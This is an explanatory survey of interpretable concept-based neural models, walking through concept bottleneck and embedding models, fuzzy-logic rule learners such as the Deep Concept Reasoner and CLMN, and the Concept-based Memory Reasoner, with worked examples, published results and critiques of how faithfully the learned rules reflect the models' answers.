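# Interpretable prediction with learned logic rules over concepts

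## Concepts, task predictors and logic rules

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that reaches its answer in two steps. It first predicts concepts, which are properties of the input that people have names for, such as "red" or "has a hooked bill". It then computes the answer only from those predictions. In some of these models, the second step evaluates a short logic rule, such as "if the fruit is red and round and not soft, it is an apple", which a person can read, dispute and sometimes edit.

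Networks that go straight from a skin photograph to a diagnosis of melanoma can be very accurate, but clinicians hesitate to use them without a way to check how they got there, as Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues note in *Measuring What Matters* (2026). If a model first predicts concepts such as dots and streaks in the lesion, the clinician can check whether the streaks are really there and whether they push the prediction in a sensible direction. Some software built on language models now uses the same design. A developer writes a fixed list of questions, which serve as the concepts, and a rule that maps the answers to an action. The language model then answers the questions.

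### From input to concepts to answer

A concept bottleneck model could identify apples on a sorting line using the concepts "red", "round" and "soft". The concept encoder, a neural network, turns the raw sensor readings for a fruit into a score between 0 and 1 for each concept, say 0.9 for red, 0.8 for round and 0.2 for soft. The task predictor then uses these three scores to classify the fruit as "apple" or "not an apple". If g is the encoder, f the task predictor and x the sensor readings, the model computes f(g(x)). The scores are called a bottleneck because the task predictor receives no other information about the fruit.

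Researchers used this idea to build face and animal recognisers in 2009, before it had its current name, but networks without concepts soon outperformed them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the approach in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They took an ordinary network, resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and trained it on examples labelled with both the concepts and the answer. They compared three training schemes. In the independent scheme, the task predictor learns from the true concept labels. In the sequential scheme, it learns from the predictions of an already trained encoder, including its mistakes. In the joint scheme, both parts learn together, and a weight λ sets how much concept errors count relative to answer errors.

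The joint model misclassified 19.9% of photographs of 200 bird species, against 17.5% for the same network without concepts and about 24% for the other two schemes. On knee x-rays graded for arthritis, the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the network without concepts. The bottleneck therefore reduced accuracy little, but both tasks came with concepts that radiologists or birdwatchers use, and an arbitrary list of properties might do much worse. Training on the concepts also worked better than looking for them afterwards. When Koh and colleagues tried to recover the bird concepts from an ordinary network, they got about 9% wrong, against 3% in the bottleneck models.

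The bottleneck allows concept interventions, in which a person corrects a concept's value and the task predictor runs again. For example, if poor light leads the encoder to score a red apple at 0.2 for "red", a person can set the value to 1, and the prediction may change from "not an apple" to "apple". On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a four-grade scale. The corrections came from the dataset's labels rather than from a radiologist at work.

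Interventions can also fail. One joint model, trained with too little weight on the concepts, got slightly worse when it received the true concept values, because its learned concepts no longer matched their labels. Interventions also helped less with a linear task predictor than with a small neural network, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

### Hard concepts, soft concepts and embeddings

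The task predictor receives a soft concept as a score and a hard concept as 0 or 1, usually after a cut at 0.5, so the fruit above becomes (1, 1, 0). Hard concepts suit logic, and each carries one bit, while a soft score can carry more. The difference between 0.80 and 0.83 for "round" may encode something about the input unrelated to roundness, and joint training can teach the task predictor to exploit it, which researchers call leakage.

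Hard concepts also have disadvantages. In the simulated interventions of *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models with hard concepts started with far lower accuracy than the paper's soft models and improved much more slowly while the user had corrected only a few concepts. They reached high accuracy only after the user had corrected a large share of the concepts.

Neither kind of task predictor helps if the concepts leave out something the task needs. A pomegranate is red, round and firm, like an apple, so no task predictor can tell them apart from those three truth values. The concept set is incomplete for that task, and adding "has a crown" would fix it. Real concept lists are often incomplete because people have to label every concept on every training example. Koh and colleagues considered adding a side channel that passes the input directly to the task predictor, but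 noted that a person who corrects "red" could not then be sure of the effect, because the side channel may carry the model's own estimate of redness.

Concept embedding models are a more careful way to widen the bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues introduced them in *Concept Embedding Models* (2022). The network computes two vectors from the input for every concept, c⁺ for the case that the concept is true and c⁻ for the case that it is false, together with a probability p that it is true. The task predictor receives the mixture

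c = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻.

This mixture of c⁺ and c⁻ is the concept embedding. If the model gives "round" a probability p of 0.1 but a person knows the fruit is round, the person can set p to 1. The embedding, which was nine-tenths c⁻, then becomes c⁺. The training procedure makes some of these corrections at random so that the task predictor learns to respond to them.

Both vectors are computed from the input, so the one named "round" can also encode information about the pomegranate's crown. This extra information improves accuracy but makes the vector harder to interpret. A person can read the probability p, but nobody can say what the individual numbers in the vector stand for.

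### Conjunctive rules and what they can express

A conjunctive rule outputs "yes" when every concept it lists has the required truth value. One can write any such rule by giving each concept one of three roles: positive (it must be true), negative (it must be false) or irrelevant. In the apple rule, "red" and "round" are positive and "soft" is negative. If "soft" were irrelevant, the rule would also accept overripe apples. If all three were irrelevant, the rule would be empty and output "yes" for everything.

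Three roles for each of three concepts give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible rules, and n concepts give 3ⁿ. The 112 concepts in the bird experiments give about 2.7 × 10⁵³ rules, far too many to try one by one, so the systems that learn rules choose a role for each concept separately.

Long conjunctions are fragile because a single wrong concept can change the result. In a test built by Skirzyński and colleagues, a model checks Sudoku boards through 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. If the encoder errs independently on 1% of concepts, the model rejects 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%, of the valid boards. Giving a concept the irrelevant role therefore shortens the rule for the reader and also prevents errors on that concept from changing the rule's result.

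Some tasks are beyond any single conjunction. Suppose a grower wants to flag fruit whose colour and softness disagree: red but hard, or soft but not red. This is the exclusive-or of "red" and "soft". The rule must accept a red, hard fruit, so "red" cannot be negative, and it must accept a soft fruit that is not red, so "red" cannot be positive either. That leaves irrelevant. The same reasoning makes "soft" irrelevant, and the rule now flags every fruit. Two rules joined by "or" solve the problem:

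(red and not soft) or (soft and not red).

Conjunctions joined by "or" can express any yes/no function of true-or-false concepts. It is enough to write one conjunction for each combination of truth values where the answer should be "yes". Some functions need many conjunctions. For example, "an odd number of these ten concepts is true" takes 512.

### Why the task predictor is hard to make readable

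Four datasets recur in the experiments on these models.

- **MNIST addition**, from Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, shows two handwritten digits and asks for their sum, from 0 to 18; the original training data label only the sum, while work on concept models often labels the digits as concepts too.
- **CelebA** holds 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces with 40 attributes such as "smiling", and experimenters use some attributes as concepts and others as the task.
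- **CUB** holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 312 attributes, of which Koh and colleagues kept 112 and gave every bird of a species the same values by majority vote.
- **CEBaB**, from Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, grew from 2,299 restaurant reviews to 15,089 texts through edits that each change one aspect of the meal; its concepts are food, service, ambiance and noise, each positive, negative or unknown, and the task is the overall rating.

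These tests are more convenient than realistic. Of 123 papers that Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed, 72 used CUB, 21 CelebA and 4 CEBaB. All three datasets have noisy labels and subjective concepts, and correcting a concept serves no clear practical purpose in any of them. CelebA's concepts can also be incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a version with 6 concepts and 256 classes, but six true-or-false values have only 64 combinations, too few to distinguish every class.

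In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024), Debot, Giannini and colleagues compared the usual task predictors. The table gives the share of inputs for which every output was correct, averaged over three runs. The concepts are complete for MNIST addition and incomplete for CelebA.

| Task predictor | MNIST addition | CelebA | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 0.0% | 49.0% | one weight per concept |
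| Decision tree | 96.7% | 49.6% | every path through the tree |
| Neural network on concepts | 97.4% | 50.3% | the effect of changing a concept |
| Concept embedding model | 92.4% | 65.4% | the same, but the vectors are opaque |
| Network without concepts | 83.3% | 65.3% | nothing in terms of concepts |

A linear layer multiplies each concept by a weight, adds the results and predicts "yes" if the total passes a threshold. It is easy to read but cannot compute exclusive-or. Suppose "red" and "soft" have weights a and b, and the constant term is t. Flagging the fruits that are only red or only soft requires a + t > 0 and b + t > 0, hence a + b + 2t > 0. Not flagging the fruits that are neither or both requires t ≤ 0 and a + b + t ≤ 0, hence a + b + 2t ≤ 0, so no weights can meet both requirements.

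The zero on MNIST addition has the same cause. The answer to "Is the sum 8?" is yes for 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 but no for 3 + 4 and 4 + 5, which is exclusive-or again. The result depends on treating each possible sum as a separate yes/no question. A linear layer that picked the highest-scoring sum could in principle add digits perfectly, so the zero reflects a limit of linear yes/no predictors rather than the difficulty of addition.

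Decision trees can handle exclusive-or, and every path through a tree reads as a rule, but they are difficult to train jointly with a neural network. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A tree provides no such direction, because a small change in a concept score either leaves the path unchanged or switches it to another branch. Designers therefore fit the tree after the encoder has finished learning, so the encoder cannot adapt to the tree. This hardly matters when the concepts are complete and easy, as the tree's 96.7% shows. When Debot and colleagues removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1, the tree fell to 77.6% and the neural network on concepts to 72.5%, while the concept embedding model stayed at 92.9%. Because the missing concepts hurt both the tree and the neural predictor, incompleteness is a separate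 problem from the choice of a readable predictor.

A neural task predictor trains smoothly and can express any of these functions, but it offers only local interpretability, which means that a person can see how one prediction came about. For example, they can change "soft" from 0 to 1 and check whether the model still predicts "apple". Global interpretability means that a person can read how any prediction could come about, before the model receives the input. With three hard concepts, one could try all eight combinations, but this is infeasible with 112 concepts, which have about 5 × 10³³ combinations.

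Logic Explained Networks, which Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues described in a 2021 paper of that name, were an early attempt to explain a neural predictor globally. The networks take concept scores as input and are trained to use few of them, and a procedure then extracts a formula. Local explanations, which cover individual predictions, can be combined into wider ones. For example, the explanation for predicting "human" might be "nose and lips" for a photograph of a face and "feet and hair and ears" for one taken from behind. Joining these with "or" gives an explanation that covers both photographs.

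*Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the concepts share a fixed total importance, and training penalises spreading it across many concepts. The extraction step then runs examples through the trained network, rounds concepts and outputs to 0 or 1, and turns each distinct "yes" case into a conjunction. It joins these with "or", starting with the most frequent, as long as the formula's accuracy on validation data keeps rising. On CUB, this network classified 93.0% of cases correctly, compared with 81.6% for a decision tree of limited height and 93.1% for an ordinary neural network.

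The network still computes the answer, however, and the formula describes the network. Barbiero and colleagues found that, on out-of-distribution data, the two agreed 99.9% of the time on CUB but only 79.1% of the time on intensive-care records, where the task was to predict which patients would recover. For about one patient in five, a doctor would have read a formula that indicated a different outcome from the network's prediction. Letting the rule itself compute the answer would close that gap, but the rule must be in a form that gradient descent can still train.

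## Writing a new rule for each input: the Deep Concept Reasoner

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner, a model in which the rule itself computes the answer. For each input, small neural networks generate one conjunctive rule per possible answer, and the model evaluates these rules on the predicted concepts. The networks use concept embeddings, the vectors that make concept embedding models accurate but hard to read. However, the rules contain only named concepts and their evaluation uses only truth values, so a reader can redo the last step by hand.

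### Writing and evaluating a rule

Gradient descent can't train through ordinary "and", "or" and "not" because, like the branches of a decision tree, they provide no useful gradient. Fuzzy logic replaces these operators with arithmetic on truth degrees, numbers from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

| Version | not x | x and y | x or y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 1 − x | min(x, y) | max(x, y) |
| Product | 1 − x | x · y | x + y − x · y |

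Both versions match ordinary logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but they differ in between. If x and y are both 0.9, "x and y" is 0.9 in the Gödel version and 0.81 in the product version. Barbiero and colleagues used the Gödel version in their experiments.

Suppose the model has to decide whether a fruit is a banana. Concept i has an embedding cᵢ and a truth degree pᵢ. The sign network takes cᵢ and outputs a number sᵢ, where 1 means the rule requires the concept to be true and 0 means the rule requires it to be false. The relevance network takes the same embedding and outputs rᵢ, where 1 means the concept belongs in the rule and 0 means the rule ignores it.

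The evaluation first checks whether the concept has the value that the sign asks for:

ℓᵢ = (not sᵢ or pᵢ) and (not pᵢ or sᵢ) = min( max(1 − sᵢ, pᵢ), max(1 − pᵢ, sᵢ) ).

It then switches off irrelevant concepts by setting their terms to 1, which has no effect in a conjunction:

mᵢ = (not rᵢ or ℓᵢ) = max(1 − rᵢ, ℓᵢ).

The answer joins all the mᵢ with "and", which in the Gödel version means taking the smallest. Here is the paper's banana example, for a soft, yellow fruit that is not round.

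| | soft | round | yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth degree p | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sign s | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Relevance r | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Has the required value, ℓ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Term in the rule, m | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest term is 1, so the model predicts "banana", and the rule is "not round and yellow". The sign network negated "soft", and this fruit is soft, but the mismatch has no effect because the relevance of "soft" is 0.

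Real networks output fractions. Suppose the truth degrees are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the signs 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9, and the relevances 0.1, 0.9 and 0.95. With the Gödel operators, the terms are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and the answer is the minimum, 0.8. With the product operators in the same formulas, the terms are about 0.94, 0.78 and 0.77, which multiply to 0.56. The difference grows with the number of concepts. If each of 112 terms is 0.99, the Gödel version gives 0.99 and the product version 0.32. A drawback of the Gödel version is that, in training, only the smallest term receives a learning signal from an example, because a slight change to any other term doesn't change the minimum.

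### How the temperature sets the length of a rule

To keep rules short, the relevance network makes the concepts compete. It gives each concept a raw score aᵢ, turns the k scores into shares that add up to 1, and compares the logarithm of each share with the average logarithm:

γᵢ = log( exp(aᵢ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₖ)) )

rᵢ = σ( γᵢ − τ · (γ₁ + … + γₖ) / k ).

The function σ maps negative numbers to values below 0.5 and positive numbers to values above it. The user chooses the temperature τ. At τ = 1, a concept counts as relevant if its raw score is above average. Raw scores of −1 for "soft" and 2 for both "round" and "yellow" give relevances of 0.12, 0.73 and 0.73. At τ = 3, the same scores give 0.81, 0.99 and 0.99, so "soft" enters the rule. At τ = 0, no relevance can reach 0.5, so the rule is empty after rounding.

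The formula also limits how many concepts a rule can leave out. A concept's relevance falls below 0.5 only if its logarithm is more than τ times as far below zero as the average. Fewer than k/τ of the k concepts can meet this condition, just as fewer than a tenth of households can earn more than ten times the average income. Barbiero and colleagues set τ to 100 in all their experiments on synthetic data, faces and molecules, which used between 2 and 30 concepts. k/τ was therefore at most 0.3, so according to the printed formula, no concept could be irrelevant and every rule had to include all of them.

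The reported rule lengths fit this description for the exclusive-or task (2.00 of two concepts) and the trigonometry task (3.00 of three), but not for CelebA (1.00 of three) or a dataset of molecules (13.57 of 30). Either those runs or the way of counting must have differed from the description. A rule that does list every concept adds little information, because a true conjunction that mentions every concept can only repeat the truth values of the input.

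### What the 2023 experiments found

Three of the experiments tested whether the model could rediscover known rules. In the exclusive-or task, the input is a point in a square, the two concepts indicate whether each coordinate exceeds 0.5, and the label is their exclusive-or. The model generated all four correct rules, such as "not c₀ and c₁, so 1". No single conjunction can express exclusive-or, but the model generates a different one for each combination of concept values.

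In the trigonometry task, three hidden numbers h₁, h₂ and h₃ generate the input. The concepts indicate which of them are positive, and the label indicates whether h₁ + h₂ is positive. The model produced the rules "c₀ and c₁ and c₂, so 1" and "not c₀ and not c₁ and not c₂, so 0", which Barbiero and colleagues count as correct. Both rules are true, but they are longer than necessary because h₃ does not affect the label. The error rates beside the rules, at most 0.02%, measure how often a rule rounded to true-or-false form disagreed with its fuzzy original. They show that rounding did no harm here, but not that the rules are the right ones.

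MNIST addition was the hardest of the three. Its 30,000 training pairs were labelled only with their sums. The Deep Concept Reasoner reached 97.4% accuracy without being given the rules of addition, while four other systems that were given the rules reached between 97.2% (DeepProbLog) and 98.0% (Logic Tensor Networks).

The Deep Concept Reasoner needed two additions to learn digits as concepts without digit labels. A sampling step made the encoder select one of ten concepts for each image. A second task predictor, an ordinary neural network, also had to predict the sum from the concepts alone, so the concept values had to encode the digits. The researchers matched the learned concepts to digits afterwards. Across 10,000 training examples, the model produced correct rules for all 100 pairs of digits and one wrong rule, used once, which gave the sum of 3 and 6 as 8.

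Barbiero and colleagues also tested whether explanations stay the same under small changes to the input that leave the prediction unchanged. They plotted the change in the explanation against the size of the change to the input and measured the area under the curve. The area for the Deep Concept Reasoner was 0.000 on exclusive-or, trigonometry and the molecules. LIME, which explains one prediction of another model by fitting a simple model around it, scored 0.984, 0.013 and 1.900. The zeros are less impressive if the rules repeat the concepts, because such a rule changes only when the concepts or the answer change.

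To test counterfactuals, or changes that would have led to a different answer, the researchers reversed concepts one by one, starting with the most relevant, and tracked how fast the model lost confidence in its original answer. The area under the resulting confidence curve, where lower is better, was 0.255 for the Deep Concept Reasoner on trigonometry, against 0.395 for a decision tree and 0.739 for XGBoost, an opaque ensemble of trees. On the molecules it was 0.705, far worse than the decision tree's 0.185. Some of the quick loss of confidence is built in, since reversing any one relevant concept makes a true conjunction false. Finding the answer that replaces the original one requires a new rule.

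The rules were also meant to explain mistakes, and the paper lists five. In the exclusive-or example, both concepts are false and the rule is "not c₀ and not c₁, so 0", but the label is 1. The rule is correct for exclusive-or, so reading it exposed a wrong label in the data.

The other four come from trigonometry. In three of them the concepts are (0, 1, 1) and the rule is "not c₀ and c₁ and c₂, so 1". In the fourth they are (0, 1, 0) and the rule is "not c₀ and c₁ and not c₂, so 0". All four answers are wrong. Barbiero and colleagues blame mispredicted concepts, but the concepts may also leave out information the task needs. If they follow the order of the hidden numbers, h₁ is negative and h₂ is positive in all four cases, so the sign of their sum depends on their sizes, which the concepts do not record. The model could then have made the same mistakes with perfectly predicted concepts.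 The rules don't show which explanation is right, because each of the five only repeats the predicted concepts and adds the model's answer.

### How the sign network can decide the answer

With hard concepts, the networks can produce either answer for any input that has at least one relevant concept, because ℓᵢ equals 1 exactly when sᵢ = pᵢ. The sign network can produce a "yes" by setting every sign to the concept's current truth value, which makes every term true. Reversing the sign of one relevant concept then changes the answer to "no", since one false term makes the whole conjunction false. With soft concepts, a sign of 1 gives ℓᵢ = pᵢ and a sign of 0 gives ℓᵢ = 1 − pᵢ, so the network loses this control only when the concept's score is near 0.5.

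The embedding can supply everything this requires, because it reflects the truth value pᵢ and can also carry other information from the input, including the answer.

The pomegranate in the earlier example has the same three truth values as the apple, but the Deep Concept Reasoner can tell the two fruits apart if the embedding named "round" records the crown. For the apple it writes "red and round and not soft", which is true. For the pomegranate it can write "red and not round and not soft", which is false, so it correctly answers "not an apple". According to the second rule, the fruit is not an apple because it is round. The formulas allow this, and the training objective rewards the correct answer whether or not the rule matches anyone's idea of an apple.

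The experiments suggest that the model depends on such information. Its largest gains over predictors that receive only truth values, up to about 25% in ROC AUC, came on tasks where truth values are not enough to determine the label. (ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 50% is chance.) In one of these tasks, the input is two arrows. The concepts say whether each arrow points the same way as a fixed reference arrow, and the label says whether the two arrows point the same way as each other. Two inputs can therefore have identical concepts but different labels. With hard concepts, the model can classify both correctly only by writing different rules for them, and the difference between the rules must come from the embeddings.

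On CelebA, Barbiero and colleagues trained on the three most common attributes and tested on the third, fourth and fifth most common. Predictors that used only truth values gave near-random results, while the Deep Concept Reasoner still worked. Barbiero and colleagues credit the extra information in the embeddings and regard it as a strength, which it is for accuracy.

A later experiment by Debot and colleagues supports this. When they removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST addition, the decision tree did much worse, but the Deep Concept Reasoner's accuracy rose from 90.7% to 92.2%. Rules that lack a concept for "the first digit is 0" cannot add 0 and 7 by logic alone, so the networks that write the rules must have compensated for the missing concepts.

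Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, therefore count the generated rule as a sidechannel, a path by which information reaches the answer without passing through the concepts. In their example, an input has five true concepts and the network generates the rule "c₁ and c₂ and c₃ and c₄ and c₅". The rules "c₁ and c₂", "c₁" and even the empty rule would have given the same answer, and a reader cannot find out why the network generated the long one. If it had generated the empty rule, the concepts would not have affected the answer.

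Debot and Marra also proposed a test of how much a model relies on its sidechannel. They replace the sidechannel with one that is the same for every input and count how often the answer stays the same. For the Deep Concept Reasoner, this leaves one fixed conjunction per answer, which is no more expressive than a linear layer. On MNIST addition, the model could be accurate when it relied on the sidechannel but was very inaccurate when it did not, even though the digits fully determine the sum. Their version of the model differs from the original because it uses hard concepts and product logic and leaves out the competition among concepts, but the limit on a fixed conjunction holds for both.

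The rule a person reads is still the one the model evaluated, unlike the formulas extracted from the networks of 2021. On MNIST addition, the rules were almost always sensible. A doctor who sees the concept values and the rule can check the arithmetic and notice an absurd condition. But the doctor cannot assume that the same rule will apply after a concept is corrected, because the correction changes the concept's embedding as well as its truth value, and the networks may then produce a different rule.

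### Joining the rules of many inputs

To see how the model behaves in general, a reader can collect the rules it wrote during training. Barbiero and colleagues round the rules for each class to true-or-false form and join them with "or". For exclusive-or, this gives the correct rule for the answer 1, "(not c₀ and c₁) or (c₀ and not c₁)".

In general, the joined formula is only an approximation of the model. One reason is that, for a new input, the networks can write a rule they never wrote in training. Even if they never did, the formula could still differ from the model, because it applies every rule to every input, whereas the model applies each rule only to the input it wrote it for. The model's one mistake on MNIST addition shows this second effect. For a 3 followed by a 6, the model wrote the rule for 9 on 89 occasions and the rule for 8 once. When these rules are joined with "or", every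 such pair adds up to both 9 and 8. Deleting rare rules would simplify the formula, but it would also hide the fact that the model sometimes makes this mistake.

With the two arrows, inputs with the same concepts often have different labels, so a model that gets them right has to put the same combination of concepts into the formulas for both answers. The formulas then contradict each other, and only the embeddings contain the information that decides between them. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that "global rules may not perfectly align with the exact reasoning of the model". Debot and colleagues conclude that as long as the model writes its rules one input at a time, nobody can inspect them all, add an expert's rule or verify the model before using it, so they propose a fixed memory of rules instead.

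### How the model fared in later comparisons

The Deep Concept Reasoner did poorly in the 2024 comparison by Debot and colleagues, discussed in the previous section. On CelebA, it got every output right for 35.65% of the photographs, compared with 49.0% for a linear layer. On the restaurant reviews of CEBaB, it reached 67.3%, compared with 83.2% for a decision tree. On the bird photographs of CUB, its ROC AUC was 50.00, which is chance, with no variation across three runs. A model that gives every photograph the same score gets exactly this result. The bird test was hard for all the models because each of its ten species appears in only about 0.5% of the photographs. The decision tree scored 51.8 and a network without concepts scored 64.1.

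These numbers are not a clean test of the 2023 design, because Debot and colleagues used different logic settings: hard concepts, product logic and a temperature of 10. At that temperature, at most 11 of the 112 bird concepts can be irrelevant, so each rule has to list at least 101. If the sign network outputs 0.5 for every concept at the start of training, the product of 112 such terms is about 2 × 10⁻³⁴, and every rule is practically false for every bird. Gödel logic would give 0.5. This may be why the model failed to train on CUB, although the comparison does not separate the effect of the settings from that of the method. In either case, the problem lies in training, since the networks can in principle produce a rule for whatever answer is correct.

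A newer study, *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026), compares several task predictors on concepts from the same encoder. It reports macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one score per class and averages the scores over the classes.

| Dataset | Deep Concept Reasoner | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| CUB (200 bird species, 112 concepts) | 25.4 | 43.6 |
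| SUN (717 kinds of scene, 102 concepts) | 0.0 | 10.9 |
| Derm7pt (5 groups of skin diagnoses, 12 concepts) | 31.8 | 36.5 |

Logistic regression is the usual linear predictor. The table shows results from training with predicted concepts. Training with true concepts gave the same order on all three datasets.

This test, too, departs from the original. To treat all predictors alike, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez computed the embeddings from the concept scores and withheld the image, so the networks could not use anything that the concepts left out. That removes the model's main advantage, but it does not explain why the model lost to logistic regression, which had the same concepts. The temperature is probably not the cause, because the researchers tried 100, 10 and 1 and used validation data to choose among them. Product logic might still be part of the difficulty for rule learners of this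 kind. As the researchers point out for their own system, training under product logic cannot adjust a conjunction using an example in which two of its conditions are completely false.

### When the rule does not produce the answer

*CLMN* (Yang, 2025) applies the two rule-writing networks to text. A language model such as BERT turns a restaurant review into a vector, and further layers predict concepts such as "food" and "noise" and compute their embeddings. One branch then writes and evaluates a rule. The other combines the text vector with the concept embeddings to predict the rating directly, and the system outputs that prediction.

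With BERT, the rules alone are right for 65.35% of reviews and the final output for 69.26%. BERT without any concepts gets 69.49%. With RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, the rules reach 64.68% and the final output 71.56%. Yang presents this as interpretability with almost no loss of accuracy, and explains the gap between the rules and the final output by saying that the concepts cannot fully explain some of the labels.

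The rule branch has a problem of its own. In the notation used above, the formula that Yang prints for it is

y = min over all concepts of max(1 − sᵢ, rᵢ).

The formula does not include the truth degree pᵢ, so whether the food was good can affect the result only through the embedding, from which the networks compute s and r. A concept with positive sign and zero relevance also makes the rule false, whereas the earlier Deep Concept Reasoner would have ignored it.

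In an ablation, Yang switched parts of the BERT version's training on and off and found that these parts are only loosely connected. All figures are percentages of correct predictions.

| Training objective | Concepts | Rules | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output only | 71.76 | 8.35 | 68.63 |
| Final output and concepts | 87.26 | 19.59 | 69.57 |
| Final output and rules | 26.46 | 67.32 | 67.51 |
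| All three | 85.85 | 65.35 | 69.26 |

From the first row to the last, the rules go from nearly always wrong to mostly right, but the final output improves by less than one point. The third row is more troubling because the rules are most accurate there, even though about three quarters of the concept predictions are wrong. If a rule names food and noise but predicts the rating equally well whether or not the system has correctly identified what the review says about them, the prediction is not based on food and noise.

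It is unclear what such a rule explains. When the two branches agree, the rule is a possible justification for an answer the system reached another way. When they disagree, the rule supports a different answer. We can't tell how often they agree from their accuracies of 65.35% and 69.26%, which are consistent with agreement on anywhere from 35% to 96% of the reviews. In the Deep Concept Reasoner, the answer is the rule's result, so a person who doubts the rule has reason to doubt the answer. CLMN's final output would stay the same even if a reader showed that its rule was nonsense.

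## Selecting a rule from a learned memory: the Concept-based Memory Reasoner

The Concept-based Memory Reasoner, which Debot and colleagues published in 2024, learns a limited number of conjunctive rules in training and keeps them in a rulebook, rather than writing a new rule for each input. For each input, a neural network called the rule selector chooses one of these rules, which then computes the answer from the predicted concepts. The rules stop changing when training ends, so a person can print all of them before the model is used. In one run on the CEBaB restaurant reviews, the rulebook had twelve rules, seven for "negative" and five for "positive".

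### How the model stores and selects rules

The model combines three probabilities:

p(y, r, c | x) = p(y | c, r) · p(r | x) · p(c | x).

In this formula, x is the input, c the truth values of the concepts, r a rule, and y the answer (1 for "yes" and 0 for "no"). The concept encoder supplies p(c | x) and the rule selector supplies p(r | x). The term p(y | c, r) is 1 if evaluating the rule on the concepts gives y and 0 otherwise, with no neural network involved. In a task with several possible answers, such as the 19 sums of MNIST addition, each answer has its own rules, but all the answers share one concept encoder.

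The selector cannot score all 3ⁿ possible rules for n concepts, so it scores the entries of the rulebook instead. If s is the number of an entry, then

p(r | x) = Σₛ p(s | x) · p(r | s).

Only the choice of an entry, p(s | x), depends on the input. The content of the entry, p(r | s), is the same for every input, so a person can read it in advance.

The model stores each entry as a rule embedding, a vector of 100 to 1,000 numbers that training adjusts. Unlike the concept embeddings of the Deep Concept Reasoner, this vector holds nothing about the current input. A small decoder network turns it into three probabilities for every concept, one per role. In an example by Debot and colleagues, the task is to recognise apples and the concepts are "red", "square" and "table" (the object is on a table). For one entry, the decoder gives these probabilities:

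| Role | red | square | table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Negative | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Irrelevant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

During training, this entry stands for all 27 possible rules at once, some far more probable than others. After training, the model keeps only the most probable role of each concept, so the entry becomes the single rule "red and not square". Debot and colleagues report that the role probabilities are usually close to 0 or 1 by then, so this step should change few predictions.

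### One prediction, step by step

Suppose the rulebook for "apple" has two rules. Rule 1 is "red and not square", and rule 2 is "not red and table". For a new image, the selector gives rule 1 a weight of 0.9 and rule 2 a weight of 0.1. The concept encoder gives probabilities of 0.9 for "red", 0.1 for "square" and 0.2 for "table".

To evaluate a rule, the model multiplies together one factor per concept. The factor is the concept's probability if its role in the rule is positive, 1 minus that probability if its role is negative, and 1 if the concept is irrelevant. The model then weights each rule's result by the selector's score for that rule and adds up the weighted results.

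| Rule | Selector | Value of the rule | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| red and not square | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.729 |
| not red and table | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.002 |

The model therefore predicts "apple" with a probability of 0.731.

With hard concepts, the encoder's output becomes red = 1, square = 0 and table = 0. "Red and not square" is true and "not red and table" is false, so the result is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The difference between 0.731 and 0.9 comes from the encoder's uncertainty about "red" and "square", which hard concepts discard. The 0.9 reflects only the weight the selector gives to rules that are true for this input. Debot and colleagues used hard concepts in all their experiments to prevent leakage through the scores.

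The model averages over the whole rulebook, so "select" is a loose term. If the weights were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and only the rule with weight 0.4 were true, the result would be 0.4 and the model would answer "no" even though its top rule was true. This cannot happen when the selector is nearly certain, but otherwise a reader needs the weights as well as the rule to understand the answer.

### Training without trying every rule

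The training data give the correct concepts ĉ and the correct answer ŷ for each input. Training maximises the probability that the model assigns to both, which for one example means maximising

log p(ĉ | x) + log Σₛ p(s | x) · p(ŷ | ĉ, s).

The difficult quantity is p(y = 1 | c, s), the probability that entry s gives a "yes" for the concepts c. In principle, one would have to go through all 3ⁿ rules the entry could stand for and add up the probabilities of those that are true. There is a shortcut because the decoder chooses the role of each concept independently and a conjunction is true only if every concept passes. The sum over all rules then splits into one small sum per concept:

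p(y = 1 | c, s) = ∏ᵢ ( p(irrelevantᵢ | s) + p(positiveᵢ | s) · [cᵢ = 1] + p(negativeᵢ | s) · [cᵢ = 0] ).

A condition in square brackets equals 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. For the entry in the example above and a fruit that is red, not square and not on a table, the product is (0.1 + 0.7) × (0.1 + 0.8) × (0.9 + 0.0) = 0.648. Eight of the 27 possible rules accept this fruit, and their combined probability is 0.648.

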